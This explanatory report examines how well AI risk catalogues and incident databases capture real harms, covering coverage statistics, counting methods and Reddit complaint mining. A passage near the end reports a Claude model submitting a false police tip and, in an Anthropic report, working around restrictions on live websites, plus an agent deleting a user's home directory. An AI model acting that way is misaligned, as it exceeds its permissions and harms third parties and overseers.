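# Whether catalogues of AI risks can anticipate the harms of wider AI use

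## What is a threat catalogue, and in what ways can it be incomplete?

A threat catalogue is a structured list, written in advance, of the ways artificial intelligence (AI) might cause harm. It is based on argument, experiment and the study of earlier systems. Governments, companies and academic researchers publish these lists under names like risk taxonomy, risk framework and risk repository. Some cover a single kind of system, such as chatbots, while others try to cover everything from biased hiring software to the loss of human control over machines. Developers use them as checklists before releasing a product, and auditors may use them again afterwards. Gaps matter because developers and auditors will test for a harm missing from the checklist only by chance.

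Five terms that are near-synonyms in ordinary speech have distinct meanings here, which can be illustrated by a police force that runs photographs of suspects through face-recognition software. *Harm* is damage that has already happened to a person, a group, an institution or the environment, such as an innocent man spending two nights in a cell because the software matched his face to someone else's. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm, in this case the false match and the arrest. A *hazard* is a condition or event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. A neighbouring city has a hazard if it installed the same faulty software last week and has not yet arrested anyone because of it. A *risk* is a possible harm with some likelihood and some severity. For the neighbouring city, these are the chance that it will jail an innocent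 person this year and how bad that would be for him. A *threat model* is an account of the steps by which a particular harm could come about. Here, the developer trains the software on too few photographs of dark-skinned people, the software errs more often on their faces, an officer treats a match as proof, and no one checks the man's alibi.

A catalogue lists risks, whereas an *incident database* lists incidents, which its compilers record after the event, mostly from news reports. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, keeps one of each, and in its guide to them it tells users to distinguish reported incidents from predicted risks. The distinction is not strict, because some catalogued risks are derived from incidents. The group's *Repository Update* (2025) describes the lists added to its catalogue in December 2025, including one derived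 from 499 publicly reported incidents and another, on chatbots, that started from 135.

### Inside the MIT AI Risk Repository

The makers of that catalogue, the MIT AI Risk Repository, collected other people's lists of AI risks, extracted the individual risks and sorted them. The first edition, *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), contains 777 risks from 43 frameworks. The journal version, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), contains 1,725 from 74.

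On 4 April 2024, the team searched Scopus, an index of academic publications, and seven preprint servers for English-language documents that combined a term for AI, a term such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and a term such as "risk" or "harm". With later additions from reference lists and experts, this produced 17,288 records. The reviewers screened them using ASReview, a program that learned from their early decisions which records were likely to be relevant and moved those to the front. They stopped after 50 irrelevant records in a row, having screened 7,945. They then read 91 documents in full and kept 43.

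Only 21 of those 43 came from the database search. Thirteen came from following citations forwards and backwards, and nine from experts. The ranking program also placed one of four papers that the team already knew to be essential several thousand records down the queue, which Slattery and colleagues attributed to a bug. A second model found it within two records. By December 2025, people had recommended 122 further documents for the repository, and the team had accepted 31.

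A catalogue's completeness depends on its inclusion rules as much as on the search. The team left out documents in other languages, documents about a single sector or place, and documents about only one category of risk. These rules are sensible for a general reference work, but they exclude a harm known only to radiologists or described only in Korean.

Five of the authors then copied the risks into a spreadsheet, keeping the original wording. They recorded both categories and sub-categories, so a heading such as "Privacy risks" is one entry, and a line beneath it about leaking sensitive information can be another. They then coded the entries, which means they assigned each one to a place in a classification. They used a method called best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers sort a batch of entries into an existing classification, change the classification to make room for those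 that don't fit, and repeat until few are left over. The team produced two classifications because some of the frameworks were about how risks arise and others were about what damage they do.

The *causal taxonomy* classifies risks by how they arise. It grew out of a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and sorts each entry by whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether the risk occurs before or after the system's release. Each of these categories also has an "other" option. Using a language model to write fake news for political gain, for example, is classed as human, intentional and post-deployment, which is the most common combination, with 18% of entries. Unintended actions by AI systems after release make up another 14%. Overall, 62% of entries concern the time after release and 13% the time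 before it. Slattery and colleagues wonder whether this leaves dangers in development under-examined, but they add that the proper balance depends on how frequent and severe the risks are, and they did not collect evidence on either.

The *domain taxonomy* sorts entries by the kind of damage. It started from a 2022 classification of risks from language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind. It now has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains, or risk types. The table shows the percentage of frameworks in which Slattery and colleagues found each type.

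| Domain | Risk types, with the share of frameworks that mention each |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | unfair discrimination and misrepresentation (63%); exposure to toxic content (33%); unequal performance across groups (16%) |
| Privacy and security | compromise of privacy (56%); security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them (34%) |
| Misinformation | false or misleading information (37%); pollution of the information ecosystem (16%) |
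| Malicious actors and misuse | disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (51%); cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (60%); fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (37%) |
| Human–computer interaction | overreliance and unsafe use (33%); loss of human agency and autonomy (34%) |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | concentration of power (41%); inequality and worse jobs (44%); devaluation of human effort (32%); competitive dynamics (21%); governance failure (27%); environmental harm (38%) |
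| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones (49%); dangerous capabilities (26%); lack of capability or robustness (56%); lack of transparency (30%); AI welfare and rights (3%); multi-agent risks (7%) |

The team could place 1,506 of the 1,725 entries in this scheme. Most of the rest were too vague or were not risks. One entry, for instance, was just "Governance - Regulation", with no explanation of what could go wrong. A single person coded each entry, with discussion where needed. Nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would sort the entries the same way.

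The repository also has no column for likelihood or severity, so plagiarism and a pandemic can each take up one line with no rating to distinguish them. Strictly speaking, an entry describes a possible harm but leaves out part of what makes it a risk.

### How much a single framework covers

In August 2024 the university's computer science laboratory, MIT CSAIL, announced the repository and reported that even the most thorough framework overlooked about 30% of the risks in it. That percentage refers to the 23 types of risk the repository then had, not to individual entries. The most thorough framework, a 2024 report on AI assistants by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, covered 16 types, or 70%. The average framework covered 34%, or roughly 8 types, and nearly a quarter covered less than 20%.

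The 30% figure is now out of date. The fullest framework in the 2026 edition is a 2024 catalogue by Rokas Gipiškis and colleagues, which covers 20 of the 24 types and so misses about 17%. The four it lacks are unequal performance across groups, pollution of the information ecosystem, devaluation of human effort, and AI welfare. The Gabriel report's coverage fell from 70% to 67% only because the team had added a type. The average has hardly changed. Slattery and colleagues put it at 8 of the 24 types, with a range from 1 to 20.

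An average of one third makes the documents look less complete than they are, partly because some were never meant to be general. A 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues covers only dangers from AI systems interacting with one another, so it scores 1 out of 24. The coders also put each entry under the single most relevant type, so a passage on AI-written propaganda, which might fit under misinformation or misuse, counts towards only one of them. But scores can also overstate coverage, because one thin sentence on a type counts as covering it.

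These percentages have a more basic limit, because they measure each framework only against the 24 types that the frameworks mention between them. In the published coding, the Gipiškis catalogue, a 2025 taxonomy by Risto Uuk and colleagues and IBM's 2025 list together cover all 24, so an organisation could bring its own list up to the others' coverage by reading those three. But a kind of harm that appears in no framework doesn't lower any framework's score. The coverage figures are good evidence that a single list is a poor guide to what other people have thought of, but they don't show how much everyone has missed.

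### Reading the growth figures

On that second question, the repository's growth could be used to argue either that many risks are still to be found or that the catalogue is close to full. The first 43 frameworks supplied 777 entries, about 18 each, and the next 31 supplied 948, about 31 each, so new lists still seem to be adding risks. Over the same period, however, the number of risk types rose only from 23 to 24, which suggests that few new types remain to be found.

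The April 2025 edition of the repository added "multi-agent risks", according to Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a law firm's summary of the changes. These are risks from AI systems that fail to coordinate, come into conflict, or collude. One example from Slattery and colleagues combines driving models trained on American habits of yielding to emergency vehicles with models trained on Indian ones. All the models act to clear a path for the ambulance, but together they block traffic in 77.5% of scenarios.

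Splitting the growth by edition already spoils the picture of acceleration.

| Edition | Frameworks | Entries | New entries per new framework | Risk types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 777 | 18 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | 38 | 24 |
| March 2026 | 74 | 1,725 | 13 | 24 |

The average of 31 entries per framework combines a sharp rise with a later fall. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's rounded figures, nine frameworks in the April 2025 update added about 600 entries, or about 67 each. The rise and fall are more likely because a few of the new documents divided their subject into very narrow categories than because the world briefly became much more dangerous.

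Several entries can describe the same risk. Slattery and colleagues use the phrase "1,725 distinct risks" at one point, but their method copies every category from every framework, so the same danger is entered again each time a framework lists it. More than half of the frameworks mention the compromise of privacy, and about 5% of all entries, or roughly 80, concern it. Those entries no doubt differ in detail, but they don't describe 80 separate risks. Weidinger's group alone contributed three frameworks, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, whose risks Slattery and colleagues describe as near-identical.

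So the rising count of entries does not establish that new risks keep appearing. The flat count of types is no better as evidence that the list is nearly finished, partly because the types are so broad. "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" covers malware, nerve agents and armed drones. An entirely new weapon would go under the same type, and the total would stay at 24. The number of types also depends on the people sorting. While working through the original 777 entries, the team had 24 types at one stage, then 22, and settled on 23. Lethal autonomous weapons were a separate type for a while, and dangerous capabilities were split from another type in the last round.

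The other reason is that frameworks borrow from one another. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by netting some, marking them, putting them back and netting again. If they mark 100 fish, and 50 of the 100 in the second catch are marked, the pond holds about 200 (100 × 100 ÷ 50). A large overlap between the catches means that few fish are left uncounted, but only if marked fish are no more likely than others to be caught the second time. A risk that is already in one framework is more likely to be listed in another, because people writing a new framework have usually read the old ones. Weidinger's 2021 paper had 1,106 citations by November 2025, more than any other framework in the collection, and a risk that appears there is very likely to appear in the next list. The repository's own team found 13 of its first 43 documents by following citations, and took its domain taxonomy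 from Weidinger's group. Agreement among the 74 frameworks is therefore much weaker evidence that few risks are missing than it would be if they had been written independently.

### Undercount, omission and misweighting

"Incomplete" can mean at least three things here, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

An *undercount* is harm of a known kind that nobody records. Suppose a bank's software rejects a mortgage application because of a pattern it has learned about the applicant's neighbourhood. The applicant does not know that software made the decision, no journalist hears of it, and nobody adds it to an incident database. Discrimination is in 63% of the frameworks, more than any other type, so the gap here is in the incident records rather than the catalogues.

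An *omission* is a kind of harm that will matter but is on no list. We can't give a current example, because naming one would put it on a list, but the repository's first edition had a gap that may qualify. In August 2024, it had 23 types of risk and no heading for what happens when AI systems act on one another. The five frameworks in which the coders found multi-agent risks were all added later. If such failures turn out to be serious, the missing heading was an omission, and it came to light only because other people had been writing about the problem. One of the five, a 2024 research agenda by Usman Anwar and colleagues, was not added until December 2025.

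Questions that people can state but not answer, such as how much money people will lose to AI-assisted fraud next year, are usually called "known unknowns". Questions that nobody has yet thought to ask are called "unknown unknowns".

*Misweighting* happens when a listed harm turns out much larger, smaller, earlier or later than its place in the catalogue suggested. Weidinger and colleagues labelled each risk in their 2022 taxonomy as either "observed" or "anticipated". They labelled cheaper disinformation as observed, and fraud and help with writing malicious code as anticipated. A company that used these labels to set its priorities would have spent money on disinformation first. If fraud then became the bigger problem, the company would have been badly prepared for it, even though the taxonomy had listed it years earlier.

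The MIT repository assigns no weights to risks, so it cannot explicitly misjudge their importance. But readers may treat the number of frameworks that mention a risk as a measure of its importance. That would rank discrimination first and AI welfare last, based only on how often people have written about them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since asked 272 experts to rank AI risks by severity, which at least makes the judgement explicit, so later events can prove it wrong.

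## How much of the harm already happening do the records show?

Researchers who count AI harm mostly use three public databases. Volunteers submit material to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and editors curate it. The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository works in much the same way but accepts a wider range of material. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has a largely automated database called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). All three depend on the news. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) pooled 9,705 articles from three incident datasets and cautions that they document what organisations announce and what courts, regulators and journalists make visible.

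### How a case gets in

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the paper that introduced the AIID, took aviation as one of its models. After an air accident, investigators combine flight logs with expert analysis and file the results for the whole industry to learn from. The AIID's editors have no flight logs and work mostly from press articles that somebody happened to read. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, report that the database held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named people. Most of these contributors come across an article and send it in. Some also set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search in other languages.

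An editor then applies three tests from the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). The source must describe a specific event, so that the editor can say what happened, to whom and in what setting. The harm must be one that probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. And it must be more than ordinary friction. Near misses count if something outside the system prevented the harm, as when a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a fraudster who is using a cloned voice. A wrong answer from a chatbot that nobody acts on usually doesn't count. The editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

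The AIAAIC Repository also takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. It covers controversies as well as harms, so it has an entry on the material Adobe used to train its image generator, Firefly. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that the repository had 905 entries on 5 May 2024, compared with 657 in the AIID.

The OECD's monitor uses Event Registry, a commercial news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". About 1,000 events a day have some connection with AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event gets the most common label among its articles. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents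 and Hazards Monitor* reports around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. It also says that these are probably only a subset of what happens.

The monitor adds new articles to an existing event for four days. A later article, such as one about a lawsuit, is likely to appear as a separate event. Mengesha and colleagues also found trend stories and general warnings among the incidents. They counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. It has over six times as many incidents as the AIID, but duplicates account for some of the difference.

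Anyone who pools the databases therefore gets mostly OECD material. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. For 112 of the incidents, the reports had too little detail to show what kind of harm the child had suffered.

### Harm that never arrives

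Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel with six filters. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise that AI played a part, and a record has to exist. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. The losses compound, so 53% of cases would reach the database if nine in ten passed each filter, but fewer than 2% would if half did. The real pass rates are unknown and probably differ enormously between kinds of harm.

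Incident databases most readily record harm that is sudden, strange and obviously due to AI, and whose victim speaks English and has the means to complain. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, adds that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI also has a great many users, so its high ranking could reflect heavy use, heavy press coverage or both.

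Familiar harms can also go unrecorded. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that the occurrence of AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but that there is limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are. Mengesha and colleagues argue that once a harm is widespread, researchers need surveys and data from the platforms instead of individual reports.

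Other victims, like the mortgage applicant whose neighbourhood counted against them, cannot trace their harm to AI. Mengesha and colleagues give a similar example, in which a credit-scoring model marks down residents of certain postcodes and nobody names the pattern before the lender replaces the model. More reporters would help only a little, because only the lender sees more than one borrower's refusal.

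Incident records also miss slow harms because these are not events. The AI Incident Database has published an automated sorting of 988 of its incidents by the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Misuse accounts for 283, system failures for 261, discrimination and toxic content for 219, misinformation for 109, and privacy and security for 76. If each incident has one domain, only 40 incidents, or 4%, are left for human–computer interaction and socioeconomic and environmental harm combined. A declining trade or a growing dependence on chatbots has no date and no single victim, so an editor cannot enter what happened, to whom and where. The 4% share is therefore due at least as much to the entry rules as to how common these harms are.

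### What a rising count measures

The Stanford AI Index, an annual review of the field, reports 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) calls these figures severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires reports only above high thresholds. The figures probably are far too low, but their rise from year to year could still have causes unrelated to danger.

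A yearly count is roughly the product of how much people use AI, how often a use causes harm, and what share of the harm people report. The Stanford count rose by 56% in 2024 and by 55% in 2025. A 56% rise would result if use grew by 30%, the share reported grew by 20%, and the rate of harm per use stayed the same (1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56). It would also result if use doubled, the share reported stayed the same, and the rate of harm per use fell by 22% (2 × 0.78 = 1.56).

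For one harm, Mengesha and colleagues separately estimated how many US users seek support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how often the chatbot encourages them or fails to discourage them. OpenAI has said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers multiplied that percentage by their estimate of all US chatbot users, and then by the share of poor responses. They inferred from OpenAI's figures that this share fell from about 60% in 2024 to about 8% by the end of 2025. The table compares their estimates with what they found in the databases.

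| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 10 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a poor response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
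| Share of these conversations with a poor response | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

Database entries rose six- to tenfold, while the estimated harm rose by a factor of 1.7 and the risk in any one such conversation fell by nearly half. Anyone relying on the entries alone would have concluded that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous. But 1.6 million more conversations went badly in 2025 than in 2024, which someone looking only at the falling rate might have missed.

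The estimate is rough because it treats OpenAI's users as typical of all users, including those of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented personas that is popular with teenagers. After allowing for the uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59% probability that use is rising while harm per use is falling, a 10% probability that both are rising, and a 32% probability that the data can't settle the question. The database entries and the estimates also measure different things, because most individual cases in the databases involve actual self-harm or death, while most of the millions of conversations presumably do not.

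Press attention can make a count of incidents too high or too low. More public interest in AI produces more reports, but as AI becomes ordinary, chatbot errors stop being news. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, describes both effects in the AIID and says that under-reporting is probably much the larger effect.

The OECD's monthly counts show how much the totals depend on the method of collection. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) reports about 20 incidents and hazards a month in 2018, more than 500 by late 2023, and a peak of 844 in early 2024. That one month exceeds the Stanford figures for three whole years, which total 744. Cebrian and colleagues took the rise as a sign of rapidly escalating risk and projected, in their worst case, more than 2,500 a month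 by 2030. Such a projection extends growth in press interest as well as growth in harm. The series also has a break, because the OECD replaced its older classification software with language models in November 2024 and has been re-sorting the earlier cases.

OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* compares shares of coverage rather than totals for 14 themes, including child safety and cyberattacks. This removes the effect of overall growth in coverage, but a theme's share can still fall just because journalists have found something newer to write about.

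### Estimating what two databases both miss

Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a pond, can in principle also estimate how many incidents have occurred. Suppose one database holds 800 incidents, another holds 500, and 200 are in both. The first database contains 200 of the second's 500, or 40%. If the second is a fair sample of all incidents, the first contains 40% of all incidents too, and the total is 800 ÷ 0.4 = 2,000. Together the databases hold 800 + 500 − 200 = 1,100 different incidents, so an estimated 900 are in neither.

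Two databases that read the same news are not independent catches, because a prominent story tends to reach both and an obscure one tends to reach neither. Here is an invented case with the same database totals:

| | Actual number | In the first database | In the second database | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent incidents | 500 | 300 (60%) | 250 (50%) | 150 |
| Obscure incidents | 2,500 | 500 (20%) | 250 (10%) | 50 |
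| All incidents | 3,000 | 800 | 500 | 200 |

Within each row the databases catch incidents independently, so the overlap is what chance would produce (60% × 50% × 500 = 150, and 20% × 10% × 2,500 = 50). The bottom row has the same 800, 500 and 200 as before, so the formula still gives 2,000. But there are 3,000 incidents, and 1,900 of them are in neither database, rather than the 900 that the estimate implies. If there were another 10,000 incidents that no newspaper covered, the last three columns and the estimate would stay the same.

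Other faults push the estimate up. If 100 of the second database's 500 entries are duplicates, it holds only 400 incidents, and the estimate should be 800 × 400 ÷ 200 = 1,600. Databases that concentrate on different countries or languages will also overlap less than they would by chance, which inflates the estimate. Both faults are plausible for the AIID and the OECD monitor. But Mengesha and colleagues think the two probably draw on substantially overlapping sources, and a capture–recapture figure for them would at best estimate the number of incidents that could have made the news. Counting other incidents requires sources that don't depend on news coverage.

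### Complaints on Reddit

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) searched 5.7 million posts written on the discussion site Reddit between January 2025 and June 2026, and extracted roughly 575,000 about AI harm. The researchers, most of them at Google, used the company's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite model to read the posts, at a total cost of about $3,500.

They first wrote a filter, an instruction to the model on which posts to keep, and refined it on two sets of hand-labelled posts (124 and 310). They ran the filter on a sample from all active Reddit forums in May and June 2026 and picked the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts on AI harm. Then they applied it to 18 months of posts from those forums, excluding comments and posts under 50 words.

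Two researchers tested the filter by reading 50 posts it had kept and 50 it had rejected. It had classified 84 of the 100 correctly. Its precision, the share of kept posts that were relevant, was 70%, which implies that roughly 170,000 of the 575,000 posts it kept were irrelevant. Its recall, the share of relevant posts that it kept, was 97% in the sample, but this probably overstates its recall across all the posts. The scores imply that one of the 50 rejected posts was relevant. At the same rate, the filter would have lost about 100,000 relevant posts among the roughly 5.2 million it rejected, and its recall would be nearer 80%, although a single error is a weak basis for any estimate.

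The model next labelled every remaining post on six points, such as who suffered the harm and how serious the author thought it was, and wrote a short summary of each post. In a check of 94 posts, the labels for five of the points were right at least 80% of the time. Labels for the sixth, who was using the AI tool, were right 67% of the time. Of 100 summaries, 93 described a harm that was in the post, and 96 included the main one.

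The model built its categories from the posts themselves, not from an existing taxonomy. It pulled short phrases such as "API token leaks" out of the summaries and merged similar ones, leaving about 43,000. It then arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, and assigned each post to one or more of them. Two human checkers judged 89% of the labels correct in a sample of 60 posts, but they had agreed with each other only 72% of the time before discussing their differences. Keeping only the most common phrases suits a survey of everyday complaints but is a poor way to find harms that have so far reached only a few people.

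Most of the posts the filter caught describe fairly mild harms. User frustration accounts for 45% of posts, ahead of false or inaccurate output (16%) and psychological distress (14%). The largest subcategory is minor annoyances (99,458 posts), which the AIID's editors would reject as ordinary friction. Another 40,959 posts express anxiety about AI, and Rowe and colleagues deliberately count distress about things that have not happened as a harm in itself. The 575,000 posts are therefore not a count of incidents, and dividing them by the AIID's 1,460 would not show how much the AIID undercounts.

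Two of the researchers compared their classification with the 24 risk types in the MIT repository.

| Coverage in the Reddit classification | MIT risk types |
|---|---|
| Full (13) | unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups; compromise of privacy; security flaws and attacks; false or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem; disinformation, surveillance and influence; fraud, scams and manipulation; overreliance and unsafe use; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; lack of capability or robustness |
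| Partial (8) | cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; loss of human agency; competitive dynamics; governance failure; AI pursuing conflicting goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of transparency; multi-agent risks |
| None (3) | concentration of power; environmental harm; AI welfare and rights |

The partial matches mostly lack subjects that an ordinary user would never encounter. For example, they include cyberattacks but not weapons development. Rowe and colleagues found posts on the missing subjects, but too few to form a category.

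They also name four harms that they found on Reddit but not in the MIT list: the unfair treatment of gig workers by the software that assigns and prices their work; the use of people's data to train AI, without proper consent, inside products they already use; the extra work for staff when managers adopt AI too early; and the grief people feel when a company withdraws or alters an AI companion. The first two look like finer divisions of known risks, because the researchers' own comparison matches the gig-work subcategory to the MIT types for unequal performance and for inequality, and matches training-data consent to the devaluation of human effort.

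Grief is the strongest candidate for a real omission. Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent in any expert taxonomy they reviewed, although a coder could perhaps file it under overreliance, which includes emotional dependence. The incident databases would miss it because retiring a chatbot doesn't look like a malfunction.

Posts about AI harm became more frequent throughout the 18 months, so the researchers also tracked each subject's share of the total. They describe three trends:

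- Worries about the privacy and security of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, rose steeply in early 2026 as products that could operate a person's computer spread. One user came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory.
- Complaints about premature adoption at work grew steadily. Employees described managers who ordered them to use AI without knowing what it could do, and colleagues who left them to sort through its output.
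- Grief over AI companions, the subject of 8,477 posts, came in bursts. The largest were in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Smaller ones followed changes at Character.AI.

The third trend is the most convincing, because the bursts appeared within days of changes whose dates are public. The steady rises call for more caution, because Rowe and colleagues chose their forums by what people were posting in May and June 2026. Their sample includes forums that had filled with complaints by then but may miss those that were full of them in early 2025 and later went quiet, which biases the trends upwards.

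Reddit posts also give an incomplete record of harm. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and the researchers did not systematically test the model in languages other than English. More than 70% of the posts concern harm to the author, which helps to explain why concentrated power and environmental damage hardly appear. Nobody checked whether the events in the posts took place. The filter also dropped posts that did not explicitly mention an AI tool, so the Reddit data, like the AIID, would miss a borrower who doesn't know that software refused the loan. Rowe and colleagues call their method a scouting tool and leave open whether users' worries are a reliable early sign of actual harm.

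### A two-month delay

Grieving users could post within days because they knew at once what had changed and who had changed it. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was quickly harmless in one sense, since it ended up marked as spam. But it took two months for anyone to detect and report what had happened, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October 2026 report, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*

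Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The police had the message but presumably could not tell that a model had sent it. Anthropic could have found out sooner, but took two months to do so. Until then, journalists had nothing to report, AIID volunteers had nothing to submit, and Reddit users had nothing to complain about.

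## Do the lists match the harms that have occurred?

Incident databases miss a great deal of harm, but researchers can still compare the recorded harms with earlier warnings. Two large studies have done this, both using the headings of the MIT repository. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the recorded harms with warnings from AI developers and researchers. *Whose Risks Count?* (Simeon Allmendinger and colleagues) compares them with what companies had told their investors.

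### What developers and researchers warned about

Hugging Face is a website where companies, academics and hobbyists publish AI models for others to download. A publisher can attach a model card, a document that describes the model and usually has a section for its risks and limitations. In July 2024 the site had 765,973 models, and 461,181 of them had cards. Rao and colleagues searched the cards for sections on subjects such as bias, misuse and safety, and found that 64,116 cards (14%) had such a section. In 52,983 of those cards, the developer had not replaced the template's request for risk information. After excluding these and cards with similar omissions, the researchers had 9,668 cards, which together mentioned risks 37,401 times.

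The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract each mention and assign it to one of the repository's seven domains. They ran the sorting three times and kept a label if it came up at least twice. They did the same with the 869 incidents that the AIID held in January 2025. To represent researchers, they used the 967 entries then in the MIT repository, which people had already sorted by hand.

| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
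|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity (bias) | 44% | about 40%, together with system failure | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations (system failure) | 37% | included above | 24% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human–computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

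Developers wrote mainly about faults they could see while building and testing a model. Some of their warnings are specific, such as those about texts longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) and a bias "toward anime female characters". Bias and system failure make up 81% of their mentions of risk but 51% of the incidents. They hardly mentioned how malicious strangers might misuse the model, although misuse accounts for more than a fifth of the incidents.

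The developers' percentages also depend heavily on copying. About 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates of others, probably because people who adapt a popular model often reuse its card. Rao and colleagues counted the copies because the repository and the news also contain repetition. The 44% for bias therefore partly reflects what the publishers of a few popular models chose to write. Misuse's share of the distinct risks on model cards quadrupled between 2022 and 2024, but only to 4%.

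Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both tend to overlook misuse and misinformation. The evidence on misuse is strong for developers but weaker for researchers, because the researchers' gap is only five percentage points (17% against 22%) and some of it may come from the labelling. People sorted the researchers' risks, whereas GPT-4o sorted the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the repository, it agreed with the human labels 83% of the time. Its most common error was to choose misuse where people had chosen something else, which it did with 32 risks, or about 3% of the repository. If it made this error as often with incidents, and few errors went in the other direction, more than half of the gap would disappear. Rao and colleagues point out that many of these risks fit either heading, which is a fair defence of GPT-4o's choices but doesn't make its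 labels more comparable with the human ones.

Other attempts to sort the same database give different results. The 27% for discrimination and toxicity amounts to about 235 incidents, but the AIID's own automated sorting put only 219 under that heading, out of a larger set of 988. Human experts don't provide a firm standard either. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test in which two reviewers independently sorted ten incidents and then settled their disagreements. On the seven domains, most of the language models came about as close to the agreed answers as the reviewers had come to each other. But with only ten incidents, changing one label moves a score by ten percentage points.

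The choice of database can matter even more than the labelling. In Rao and colleagues' AIID data, fraud and manipulation make up 15% of incidents, and disinformation and surveillance 7%. These account for nearly all of the misuse, and cyberattacks and weapons for almost none. Yet 60% of the frameworks in the MIT repository mention cyberattacks and weapons, while only 37% mention fraud. *RiskNet* (2026), another collection of incidents from the news, uses the same risk types but has more cyberattacks and weapons (18%) than fraud (12%). The frameworks' emphasis therefore looks wrong when compared with the AIID but about right when compared with *RiskNet*.

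The mix of incidents also changes over time, so a comparison made in 2021 would have been more favorable to the developers. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident timeline*, fraud's share of AIID incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to AI systems that were not capable or robust enough fell.

### Entries are not forecasts

A more basic objection to the comparison with researchers is that nobody meant the share of a catalogue's entries given to a harm as a forecast of how often it would occur. *The AI Risk Repository* gives no likelihoods or severities, and the frameworks it draws on mostly list each danger once. If one of ten entries in a framework is fraud, fraud gets 10%, whether the framework's author expects a hundred victims or a million. An author who divides job losses into five kinds gives them five times as many entries as one who uses a single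 heading, even if both are equally worried.

A good catalogue should also include dangers that have caused no incidents, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, which belongs on the list because of how bad it would be. If the entries matched the AIID's percentages exactly, the catalogue would summarize past incidents and have little room for such dangers.

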